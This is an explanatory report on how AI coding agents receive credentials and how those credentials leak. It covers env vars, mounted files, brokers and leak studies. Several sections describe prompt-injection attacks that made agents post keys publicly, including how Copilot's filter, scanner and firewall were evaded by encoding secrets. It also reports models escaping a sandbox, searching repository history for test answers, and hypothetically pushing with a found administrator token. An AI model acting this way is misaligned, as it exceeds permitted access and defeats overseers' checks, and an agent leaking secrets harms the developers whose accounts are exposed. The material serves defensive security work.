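# Giving AI agents credentials safely: files, environment variables, sockets and host-side token refresh

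## Why is it risky to give an AI agent a credential?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs its tool calls, which are commands, file edits and web requests that the model writes as text. A credential is data that proves to a service that a request is authorised. Agents need credentials for most useful work because code hosts, calendars, databases and cloud services reject requests without them. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, and that text can lead an agent to give away its credentials or use them on behalf of someone other than its user.

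### Where the parts sit

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private GitHub repository and open a pull request, which is a request for the project's maintainers to merge the change. Fetching the code, pushing a new branch and opening the pull request through GitHub's API each require a credential. The tests may need another one, for a database or a private package registry, and the program that calls the model needs a key for the model provider's API.

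The model usually runs on its provider's servers. It receives and returns text, and it cannot open a file or a network connection. A program around it, called the harness, does that work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or restricted process that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. The host is everything outside the sandbox, where trusted programs run. For an agent on a laptop, the host is the laptop, including the developer's files and keychain. For a hosted agent, it is the provider's infrastructure.

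The harness can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first ran everything in one container for Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, and later moved the harness out. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent loop of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, also started inside a virtual machine and now runs outside it, while the code the model writes still runs inside. Credential safety depends mostly on what a command in the sandbox can reach, because the model chooses the commands. If a command prints a token, the harness passes the output back to the model, which sends the token to the provider's servers and into any log the harness keeps.

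A developer's machine usually holds far more credentials than an agent needs to fix one bug. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove before giving an agent even read-only access to a code directory. These include `.env` files with API keys and database passwords, Git's plaintext password file, the credential files of the three big cloud providers, package registry tokens and private keys. An agent that can read the whole home directory can therefore often access the developer's cloud account, even when its task doesn't require it.

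### The kinds of credential

An API key is a string that a service issues to an account or a program and requires with each request. GitHub's equivalent for individuals is the personal access token, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells users to treat it like a password. GitHub warns that the older "classic" kind gives access to every repository in its owner's personal account and every organisation repository the owner can access. A developer who gives an agent one of these tokens to fix a single bug gives it access to all of those repositories.

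A private key, by contrast, is one half of a mathematical pair. The service keeps the public half, and the client proves that it holds the private half by signing data, which the service checks. SSH, a protocol that many developers use to log in to servers and push code, can authenticate people this way. The private key never crosses the network, which removes one chance to steal it. But anyone who copies the key file can still sign as its owner from anywhere, unless a passphrase protects the file.

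OAuth gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that OAuth was designed to replace the practice of giving passwords to third-party applications. An application with the password had full access to the account until the owner changed the password, which shut out every other application too. Under OAuth, the owner approves the application at an authorization server, which issues an access token with a specific scope (the set of actions it permits) and lifetime. The application sends this token with each request to the service that holds the data.

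The authorization server may issue a refresh token along with the access token. The refresh token lasts longer, and the application exchanges it for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The application sends it only to the authorization server, never to the service that holds the data, so fewer machines see it. But it is more useful to a thief than an access token, because the thief may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens long after the first one has expired.

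### Why possession is enough

Most API keys and OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens. The standard for these tokens, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that works equally well for anyone who has it, without proof that they hold a cryptographic key. Its three-line example request contains the resource the client wants, the server's name, and the word "Bearer" followed by a 15-character token.

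The server checks that the string in the last line is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action, then serves the request. Nothing in the three lines ties the string to the program that first received it, so anyone who copies it can send the same request from anywhere and get the same response. API keys have this weakness too. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* calls them bearer credentials and adds that a key sent with every request is more likely to be exposed or logged.

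RFC 6750 says that a client's first duty is to keep its token from reaching unintended parties. Much of its other advice protects the token in transit. Clients must encrypt the connection and check the server's certificate, and should keep tokens out of URLs, which servers tend to log. To limit the damage from a leak, tokens should last an hour or less and work only at the service they are meant for. The first duty is much harder for an agent to meet than for a program whose developers can read every line of code that handles the token, because the agent may write new code that handles it at any moment. Encryption does not help if the agent sends the token to a stranger over an encrypted connection.

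The two OAuth standards are old, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025) is a proposed replacement for both. The version that Hardt and colleagues posted in September 2026 was still a draft.

### How text becomes an instruction

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads lead it to act for someone other than its user. This works because the developer's request, the repository's README, the bug report and the output of a failed test all reach the model as text, and the model works out its next step from all of it. Training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's, but Anthropic concedes that its own model-level safeguards shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do.

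In the bug-fix task, the hostile text could be in the bug report, in a comment inside a software library or on a documentation page. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, calls this indirect prompt injection. The attacker can only plant text for the agent to find, which is the weakest position an attacker can be in but a highly realistic one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gets text into the user's own request. Vetting the tool that fetches the text is not enough to prevent indirect injection. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a README containing hostile text into the model's context.

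A nightly script that backs up the same repository with the same GitHub token also reads the README, but only as bytes to copy. A request for the token in that file has no effect, because the script doesn't turn file contents into commands, and an attacker would have to find a bug in the code to make it do so. According to Kim and colleagues, the difference lies in the workflow, because developers largely fix the sequence of steps in traditional software beforehand, while an agent can choose its steps as it goes, based on the task and whatever it has read.

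A readable key is at risk when an agent can also read untrusted text, run commands and use the network. An outsider can reach the agent through the text, the agent can use the command line to fetch the key, and the network connection can carry it away. Removing any of these abilities would make theft much harder, but the bug-fix task needs all three. Even the agent's legitimate output can leak a secret, since everyone who can read the repository can see a pushed branch or pull request description.

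Current models resist most attempts. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, attacks on its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is more relevant to a public repository, because someone who can file one bug report can usually file another.

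### Three sources of harm

Outsiders are only part of the problem. Anthropic divides the security risks of agents by where the harm starts.

**User misuse** occurs when a user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Anthropic's examples include asking the agent to bypass an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand. A developer in a hurry might give the agent a production database password to get the tests to pass.

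**Model misbehaviour** is when the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, which can happen without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In the bug-fix task, GitHub might reject the agent's push for lack of permission, and the agent might then search the disk, find an administrator's token and push with that.

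**External attackers.** This group covers prompt injection and also conventional attacks on the software around the model, such as the harness or a proxy.

An outsider's attack can reach an agent through its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send the machine's AWS credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Although the researcher was playing an outsider, the instruction came from the user, so a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught it.

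Anthropic's approach is to keep the credential out of the sandbox, so that nothing inside can send it out, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an over-eager model or an attacker. This stops the credential from being copied out of the sandbox, but an agent that can still work with the credential can also use it to do the wrong thing.

### Reading a credential and using it

In the early design of Anthropic's Managed Agents, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. According to Anthropic, an attacker with those tokens could then have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. Anthropic decided to put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Narrowing the tokens' permissions was the more obvious fix, but Anthropic thought it relied on a guess about what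 an increasingly capable model could not do with limited access. OAuth tokens for outside tools are now stored in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right one and makes the call. Such a proxy is a broker, which is a trusted program outside the sandbox that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic's account of Git is less clear. When Anthropic sets up the sandbox, it uses each repository's token to fetch the code, then configures the local Git remote, the setting that tells Git where to push, to use it. Anthropic says that the agent never handles the token, which is a weaker claim than saying that the agent cannot read it. Git ordinarily keeps the remote setting in a plain file inside the repository, and the post doesn't give enough detail to tell whether a command in the sandbox could print the token.

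An agent that can read a credential can copy it, and whoever receives the copy can use it on any machine, for anything in its scope, until it expires or its owner revokes it. If the agent can use the credential only through another program, it is limited to what that program will do and has no credential to copy.

Engineers knew about this distinction long before language models. Many developers keep their SSH keys in a background program called ssh-agent (no relation to AI agents), which signs data on request without giving out the keys. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) says this is mainly meant to stop an attacker who gains access to the program from copying the keys, and may not stop the attacker from "stealing use of those keys". GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* explains that a remote server allowed to talk to a developer's ssh-agent has no direct access to the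 keys but can act as the developer for as long as the connection lasts.

The easiest part of the difference to measure is how long the misuse can last. The sample access token in RFC 6750 expires after 3,600 seconds, so a thief who copies it can use it for an hour at most. A classic GitHub token may have no expiry date. GitHub deletes tokens that go unused for a year, but a thief can prevent that by continuing to use the token. With a broker, the misuse stops when the owner closes the connection.

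How much an attacker can do before then depends on the broker. An ssh-agent that holds an unrestricted key will sign any request it receives, so during that time the attacker can log in to any server that accepts the key. A broker that will only push to one branch of one repository limits the attacker to that branch, though a bad commit there can still do harm if nobody reviews it.

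## How often do agents leak the secrets they can read?

There is no reliable overall figure for how often agents leak credentials. The evidence consists of one company's internal exercise, researchers' attacks on agents in everyday use, and counts of secrets that developers published by accident. The exercise gives a success rate for only one prompt. The attacks show that leaks are possible but not how often they happen, and the counts leave out every agent that could have leaked a secret and didn't.

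### One prompt, 25 runs

The closest thing to a measured leak rate comes from Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude sent out an employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, which a researcher wrote to succeed. The result shows that this prompt worked reliably (a standard 95% confidence interval is about 80% to almost 100%), but it is weak evidence of how often Claude would leak credentials under other prompts.

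The result is still far from the 0.1% single-attempt success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from who gave the instruction.

Anthropic notes that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the employee had pasted in the request, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a network rule that blocks the upload whatever its purpose and a file boundary that stops the agent from reading the directory with the AWS credentials file.

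After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

### Attacks on agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a new bug report. Some projects use it to run an agent that reviews code or answers reports. These jobs often have a key for the model and a token for the repository, and many start before anyone has read the text that triggered them.

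In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University as his collaborators. The researchers hid instructions in pull request titles, issues (bug reports and similar posts) and comments. The agents then published their credentials on GitHub, so the attackers didn't need a server to receive them.

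Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review copied the title of a pull request into its prompt. The title, written by Guan, led the agent to run shell commands and post its model key and GitHub token in a comment, as if they were security findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action also posted its model key in a public comment.

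GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because, besides the defences in the model and the prompt, GitHub had added an environment filter, a secret scanner and a network firewall. Guan writes in a post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, that he bypassed all three. He hid his instructions in a part of an issue that the model can read but that doesn't show on the page. Someone then had to assign the issue to Copilot.

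The filter failed because it covered only one process. Programs normally pass their environment variables, which are named values that often include keys, to any program they start. GitHub removed the sensitive variables from the shell that ran Copilot's commands, but not from the process that had started the shell, where a command in the shell could still read them. The agent then encoded the secrets so that the scanner didn't recognise them and pushed them to the repository. The firewall allowed the push because pushing code is part of the agent's job. Techzine counts four exposed credentials.

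Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action and disclosed it in June. Anthropic, too, had protected the most obvious route to the secret but left another open. The action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool lacked this protection. That tool could open a system file that lists a process's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to sensitive files of this type in Claude Code 2.1.128.

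Anthropic rated the flaw Guan reported to it 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Google paid a $1,337 bounty. GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. In March it had published a roadmap that included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic from Actions. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that none of the three companies published a security advisory, which would leave people running older versions with little reason to update.

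Guan showed that the attacks work, but his results don't give a success rate. The risk also depends on project settings. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, from OODA Loop, notes that GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the copies of a repository that outside contributors usually work in. This makes the pull request title attack harder for a stranger, but it would not have helped against the Gemini and Copilot attacks, which came through issues.

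In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for authorised break-in tests, reported his attacks on agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he used the vendors' default configurations, and Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets. Anthropic patched each vulnerability and paid a bounty, and Meged then found another. By the last round, he says, he could recover secrets without an outbound connection, a file write or a log entry.

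He found different problems in the other vendors' tools. Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, even in the configuration Google recommends for untrusted input. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, in its advisory. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could write data that a later stage treated as trusted. Help Net Security doesn't report a stolen secret in the Codex case.

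Meged argues that the real flaws were in the harness and that prompt injection only delivered the attack. One part of a harness may approve a command because it only reads data, while another part publishes the output, as designed. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can publish a key. He wants harnesses to check again when they use the output, since patching one route leaves the others open. Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, and much of this account relies on Meged's own claims, but Google's advisory confirms that the flaw in Gemini CLI was real.

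### Leaks without an attacker

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as requests piled up. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder, so Claude Code stops asking about commands that match it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows one rule that allows any command beginning with `npm test` and another that contains an exact web request command, including a dummy GitLab token. A real token in a command approved this way would also be saved in plain text.

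Claude Code tells Git to ignore this file, but it puts the instruction in the developer's personal Git settings rather than in the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes the security company Apiiro as saying that the instruction doesn't cover a folder that becomes a repository later, a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone has already committed.

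In early November 2026, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that more than a third of these secrets gave direct access to a database. Others were AWS keys and SSH logins, some with full root access. Apiiro's larger figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts.

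The 1.1% covers only settings files that were already public, so it is not the share of Claude Code users who leaked a secret. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, so some may have been useless, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had worked.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, counted the credentials in everything that developers pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files they later removed. It found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Of these, 5,343, or about 17%, worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell by 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why, and a number that changes this much is a poor guide to next year's leaks.

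Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found that every secret was in a rule with the exact form the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who committed them. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author, but this doesn't show whether the developer or the agent chose which files to include.

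Cherny said his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. He also recommended auto mode, in which software decides which commands to approve, but conceded that it could expose secrets in the same way. Scanning would catch only some secrets. According to iTnews, the popular scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of Apiiro's 1,122 files and TruffleHog, also popular, flagged 643, but both missed the same 215. Scanners look for known key formats or long random strings, so they may miss a password in the middle of a command if it looks like an ordinary word.

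The same settings file also appears outside GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Lakera found the file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files, about one in 13, contained credentials. That share is much higher than the one Apiiro found on GitHub, but it comes from a far smaller sample.

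Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, are another source of leaks. Hush Security, which sells protection for machine credentials, examined about 82,000 of these files from public GitHub repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, 12% of the places where a credential could go held a real one. The rest were empty or held something safer, such as a placeholder or a reference to a secret manager.

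Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the results of a query. That reasoning works for the number of exposed credentials but not for the 12%, since an incomplete sample can make a percentage too high or too low. Of the secrets Hush counted, 55% had no format that a vendor would recognise, so the researchers inferred them from names, length and randomness. They didn't try to log in with any of them.

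About a quarter of these credentials were of types that have broad access and never expire by design, which is more worrying than the 12%. Deleting a credential from the current file doesn't help much, because Git keeps old versions. Hush checked the history of 7,681 files with credentials, and in 243 of them someone had removed a secret from the current version but it was still in an earlier one.

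A developer may have typed a password into an MCP file before any agent ran, so the comparison between commits is more direct evidence of what agents do. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers public GitHub commits from 2025. According to Help Net Security's summary, *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at roughly twice the baseline rate. AI CERTs, a less reliable secondary source, gives the rates as 3.2% for those commits and 1.5% for the baseline, and reports that the gap narrowed late in the year.

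The difference doesn't prove that the agent caused the extra leaks. People who use Claude Code may build more prototypes, connect more outside services or make larger commits, and any of these could raise the rate whoever wrote the code. Help Net Security attributes the difference to the speed of development rather than to one careless assistant. The comparison could also understate a real effect, because when developers use an agent without listing it as a co-author, their commits count towards the baseline.

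Apiiro, GitGuardian, Hush and Lakera all sell security products and benefit when companies worry about leaked secrets. Their counts are still useful evidence that many of these leaks happen, but much weaker evidence of how likely a particular agent is to leak a particular secret.

### What one stolen key can cost

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, lost a model key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, with a dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login (METR, 2026). The researcher had built the dashboard largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

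An attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for its model key. The attacker could type to the agent as if they were its user, so they didn't need to hide an instruction in a document. They also added an SSH key to the server to keep access to it, and used the stolen model key for three weeks.

The credits used would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. METR's investigation found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond that key, which worked only for public models.

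METR took so long to notice partly because its normal work uses huge numbers of tokens and produces many spurious errors. Its dashboard didn't show all staff the requests that had hit a usage limit, and nobody was paying a bill that might have led them to investigate. That kind of key also couldn't be given a spending limit at the time. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can and started monitoring for unusual use.

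Other victims include an organisation that lost nearly $1 million to stolen AI access and a software architect with an unexpected bill of $25,000, according to Okta, which sells login and identity software. These individual cases don't show what a typical theft costs. Thieves can also sell the accounts they steal, and Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's finding that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. Google also found that criminals have begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools, so a key saved in such a file is at risk even if the file never leaves the developer's laptop.

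### Which leaks would a broker have prevented?

A broker could have kept Guan and Microsoft from getting the keys if it had held both the model key and the GitHub token, and if the agent's tools had been unable to read the broker's memory or files. The same is true of the secrets that Meged took from Anthropic's workflow. Copilot's parent process shows why the tools must not be able to read the broker's memory or files. A broker would not have fixed the flaw Meged found in Codex, which concerned trust in shared files. An attacker could also still have told an agent to post false comments or push bad code through the broker.

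In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a broker would have helped only if it replaced the credentials file. If the employee had set up a broker but left the old file where Claude could read it, Claude could still have sent the file out.

If a broker adds a token after a request leaves the sandbox, the approved command contains no token for Claude Code to save in its permissions, and the MCP file needs only a placeholder. But a broker that handles only web requests would have missed the 379 database passwords and 43 SSH logins among the 1,379 secrets in Apiiro's narrower count. It also can't stop a developer from pasting a password into a command.

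No one can say how many of the leaks in GitGuardian's commit comparison a broker would have prevented. Some of the secrets may have been credentials the agent needed for its work, which a broker could have held. Others may have been keys for the finished application, and a developer who gives an agent such a key to write into the code bypasses the broker.

At METR, a broker on a separate machine would have kept the attacker from copying the model key. A broker on the same server would have offered little protection, because the attacker had SSH access and might have been able to read its files. Even with a separate machine, the attacker could have kept sending requests through the broker until METR closed off the server. But the broker could have counted those requests and stopped them at a spending limit, which could not be set on the key itself.

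## What does an agent receive through an environment variable or a mounted file?

An environment variable or a mounted file gives an agent the credential itself, no matter how securely the host stored it. The two methods differ in which other programs can read the value, how long it lasts and what happens when someone replaces it.

### Source and delivery

Whoever sets up a credential for a sandbox has to choose where on the host the value comes from and, separately, how it gets into the sandbox. Warden, a program that runs Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in a container for each project, has a setting for each choice. According to Warden's *Access*, the source can be an environment variable, a file, a socket or the output of a command. The delivery method, which Warden calls "injection" (unrelated to prompt injection), can be an environment variable, a mounted file or a socket. A socket lets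 the container talk to a program on the host, so the secret can stay outside the container.

Any source that yields a value can feed a variable. Warden's example for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, starts with a token in the host's keychain and ends with a variable in the container:

1. The developer logs in to `gh` on the host. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, `gh` saves the token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if the store doesn't work.
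2. In Warden, the developer enters the command `gh auth token` as the source and the variable `GH_TOKEN` as the delivery. GitHub's *gh-auth-token* (2026) explains that this command prints the token of the active account.
3. When the container starts, Warden runs the command on the host, captures the output and sets `GH_TOKEN` to that value inside the container.
4. When the agent runs `gh`, the program finds the variable and sends the token to GitHub with its requests.

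The keychain protects the token only until Warden runs `gh auth token`. After that, the token is ordinary text that any command in the container can print.

The token is also the developer's own, and it may be a classic token with access to all of the developer's repositories. GitHub recommends setting `GH_TOKEN` directly when using a fine-grained token, a newer kind that its owner can limit to chosen repositories. In Warden, this would change where the token comes from but not how it is delivered, and it would reduce the possible damage far more than switching from a variable to a file.

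Warden's developer claims that the program never stores credentials, only the recipes for fetching them, but this doesn't limit what a command in the container can do with the token. Before a container starts, Warden also shows the user which sources are available, supposedly without reading any values. But according to Warden's *access*, the documentation of the code behind this feature, a command counts as available if it runs successfully. So Warden has to run `gh auth token` to check it, and the command prints the token even if Warden then discards it.

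If Warden finds no source for a credential, it skips that credential without an error. A container can then start without a token its agent needs, and the developer may only find out when a push fails.

The same documentation calls this method "transport", because Warden extracts the credential on the host and puts it directly into the container. The code allows for a proxy instead, but the developer has not built one.

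Container Use, another tool for running agents in containers, can fetch secrets from a password manager such as 1Password. Its configuration holds only a reference to the secret, and the tool puts the real value into an environment variable when a command runs. Its makers claim that the model never sees the value, because the tool strips secrets from logs and command output. This filtering should catch a command that prints the key, but it may not catch one that encodes the key first, as Copilot did in Guan's attack. It also doesn't stop a command from sending the key straight to a server.

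### Who else gets an environment variable

A program's environment is its set of environment variables, and by default every program it starts inherits a copy. In the bug-fix task, the agent's shell passes `GH_TOKEN` to the test runner, which passes it to any script the tests call. Only `gh` needs the token, but a malicious library among the project's dependencies could read it too, without having to trick the model.

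Ordinary services have this problem too. The developers of systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux systems, describe environment variables as problematic for secrets because child processes inherit them, their size is limited, and they handle binary data poorly. A reply in *How to get Credential into Environment variable?*, a thread on the systemd developers' mailing list, calls variables "an awful way to pass credentials to services".

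On Linux, a program can also read another program's environment through the file `/proc/<pid>/environ`, where `<pid>` is the other program's process ID. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), this file holds the environment that the program started with and doesn't show later changes. A harness that reads its key at start-up and then deletes the variable may therefore still expose the key there. Linux checks whether the reader may inspect the process, but a process running as the same user usually passes. Running the harness and the agent's commands as different users or in different containers is safer.

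Anyone who can use Docker on the host can read a container's environment variables. *Secrets Management*, a guide to Docker, warns that `docker inspect` shows them in plain text. For a mounted file, the sample `docker inspect` output in Docker's *Bind mounts* lists only the paths on the host and in the container. An agent normally can't run `docker inspect` against the host, so the variables are mostly exposed to other users and monitoring tools. *Secrets Management* also says that a password typed into a `docker run` command stays in the shell's history. Warden's `gh` example avoids this because nobody types the token.

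Environment variables on the host are also exposed, because they are plain text and other processes of the same user can see them. For this reason, Docker's *Credentials*, which covers Docker's sandboxes for agents, accepts host variables only as a fallback.

Environment variables can also leak through logs and bug reports. Docker warns that they can end up in logs when someone is debugging an error, and *Build a service*, a tutorial on Linux services, gives the example of a bug report that includes a database address with its password. When an agent runs a test that crashes and prints its whole environment, the token also goes to the model's provider, even if the model ran no command to read it and no attacker was involved.

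A running program keeps its own copy of its environment variables in memory, so changing the container's settings or the variable on the host doesn't affect it. If the developer revokes the GitHub token and logs in again, the container still has the revoked token until Warden restarts it. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, has the same limitation. Microsoft's *Secrets rotation of environment variables and mounted secrets in pods* tells operators to restart the pod (a group of containers that run together) after they change a secret. If its access token expired after an hour, an agent working all day would need a restart every hour.

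### What a mounted file gives the agent

A bind mount makes a file or directory on the host appear at a chosen path in the container. Both paths lead to the same file, so by default a command in the container can change or delete it on the host. Docker's read-only option prevents this.

Mounting a credentials file such as `~/.aws/credentials` read-only stops the agent from changing the host's file, but the agent can still read the token inside. A program has to read a token to use it, and can then print it, save it elsewhere or send it over the network.

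Preventing changes can still be important. Warden mounts the developer's Git settings read-only but leaves `known_hosts` writable so that SSH can add new servers. SSH uses the keys in this file to recognise servers, so a hijacked agent could edit it to make the developer's own computer accept an impostor. Even when a directory is mounted read-only, any other mounts inside it stay writable on Linux kernels older than 5.12. Docker includes these inner mounts by default.

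Every file on Linux has an owner and a mode, a number that sets who can read and write it. Mode 600 lets only the owner read or write the file, while mode 644 lets every user on the machine read it. Linux normally identifies users by number, not name, so an agent that runs in the container as user 1000 can open a file with mode 600 that belongs to user 1000 on the host, but an agent with a different user number can't.

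*8.2 bind mounts*, part of a Chinese Docker tutorial, lists three fixes for a container that can't open a mounted file: loosening the file's permissions, running the container as root, or giving the container's user the same user ID as the host's user. If the file holds a credential, loosening its permissions lets every user on the host read it, and running as root gives the agent's commands privileges they don't need. Matching the user IDs is safer, though it gives the agent the same access to the file as the developer.

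*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes these settings on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. On one agent's machine, the script that runs when a shell opens set 12 API keys as environment variables, including a GitHub token and AWS credentials. That agent's main configuration file, which held all its stored credentials, had mode 664, and another agent's had mode 644, so any process on those machines could read them. The company saved backups, then changed both files to mode 600 and removed the keys from the script. If the backups include the old script, they still contain the keys. Mode 600 keeps out only other users, so an agent that runs as the file's owner can still read every credential in it. This is one company's account of its own machines, so it can't show how common such settings are.

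Permissions are more useful when the agent doesn't need the credential. Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together, mounts each secret as a file under `/run/secrets`, only in the containers that the developer names. A database container can therefore receive its administrator password without the agent's container receiving it too. Within a container, file permissions can restrict the secret to one user.

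A file can also exist only in memory. Docker recommends a tmpfs mount, a directory that the host keeps in memory, as one option for credentials, because the data isn't written to disk and disappears when the container stops. Kubernetes' *Secrets* describes a similar approach, in which each machine keeps its copy of a mounted secret in memory and deletes it when the pod is deleted. This reduces the risk that a token survives in a backup or on an old disk. But a command can still read the file while the agent is working, and keeping the copy in memory doesn't protect the original secret, which Kubernetes by default stores unencrypted in its central database.

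### What a broad mount exposes

Mounting a project folder or a home directory, instead of a single credential file, can share dozens of credentials by accident. The table below gives the locations of the files on Anthropic's list and some others. The location of GitHub's file comes from a reply to raiskila (2020), who had asked where `gh` stores its login. The two files for AI agents come from caw's *Docker credentials*, the manual of a tool that shares agents' logins with containers.

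| Location | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| **Home directory** | |
| `~/.ssh/` | Private SSH keys |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | AWS access keys |
| `~/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json` | Google Cloud tokens |
| `~/.azure/` | Azure credentials |
| `~/.kube/config` | Credentials for Kubernetes clusters |
| `~/.docker/config.json` | Tokens for container image registries |
| `~/.git-credentials` | Git passwords and tokens in plain text |
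| `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` | The GitHub token, if `gh` couldn't use the credential store |
| `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, `~/.codex/auth.json` | The agents' own OAuth tokens |
| `~/.bashrc` | Any keys that the user sets as variables |
| **Project folder** | |
| `.env`, `.env.local` | API keys and database passwords |
| `.npmrc`, `.pypirc` | Package registry tokens (also common in the home directory) |
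| `*-service-account.json` | Google Cloud service account keys |
| `*.pem`, `*.key` | Private keys |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Approved commands, including any tokens typed into them |
| `.git/` | Secrets that someone committed and later deleted |

Some of these files look safer than they are. Docker's configuration file may hold a password in base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. The Kubernetes documentation describes such a value as "obscured but not secret".

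Anthropic advises developers not to mount `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` or `~/.config`, and to consider copying only the source files the agent needs. Filtering files by name will miss a password in `notes.txt`. A fresh clone of the repository is a better starting point because it leaves out the `.env` files that Git usually ignores, though it still includes old secrets in the project's history. Warden can start a project from a clone address as well as from a folder on the host (Warden's *Getting Started*).

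### Why a mounted file can go stale

A mounted file that someone changes on the host should change in the container too, since both paths lead to the same file. But the container sometimes still shows the old contents. *File mount does not update with changes from host* (greg0ire, 2015) reports this for a web server's settings file, and people were still adding complaints and workarounds in 2022.

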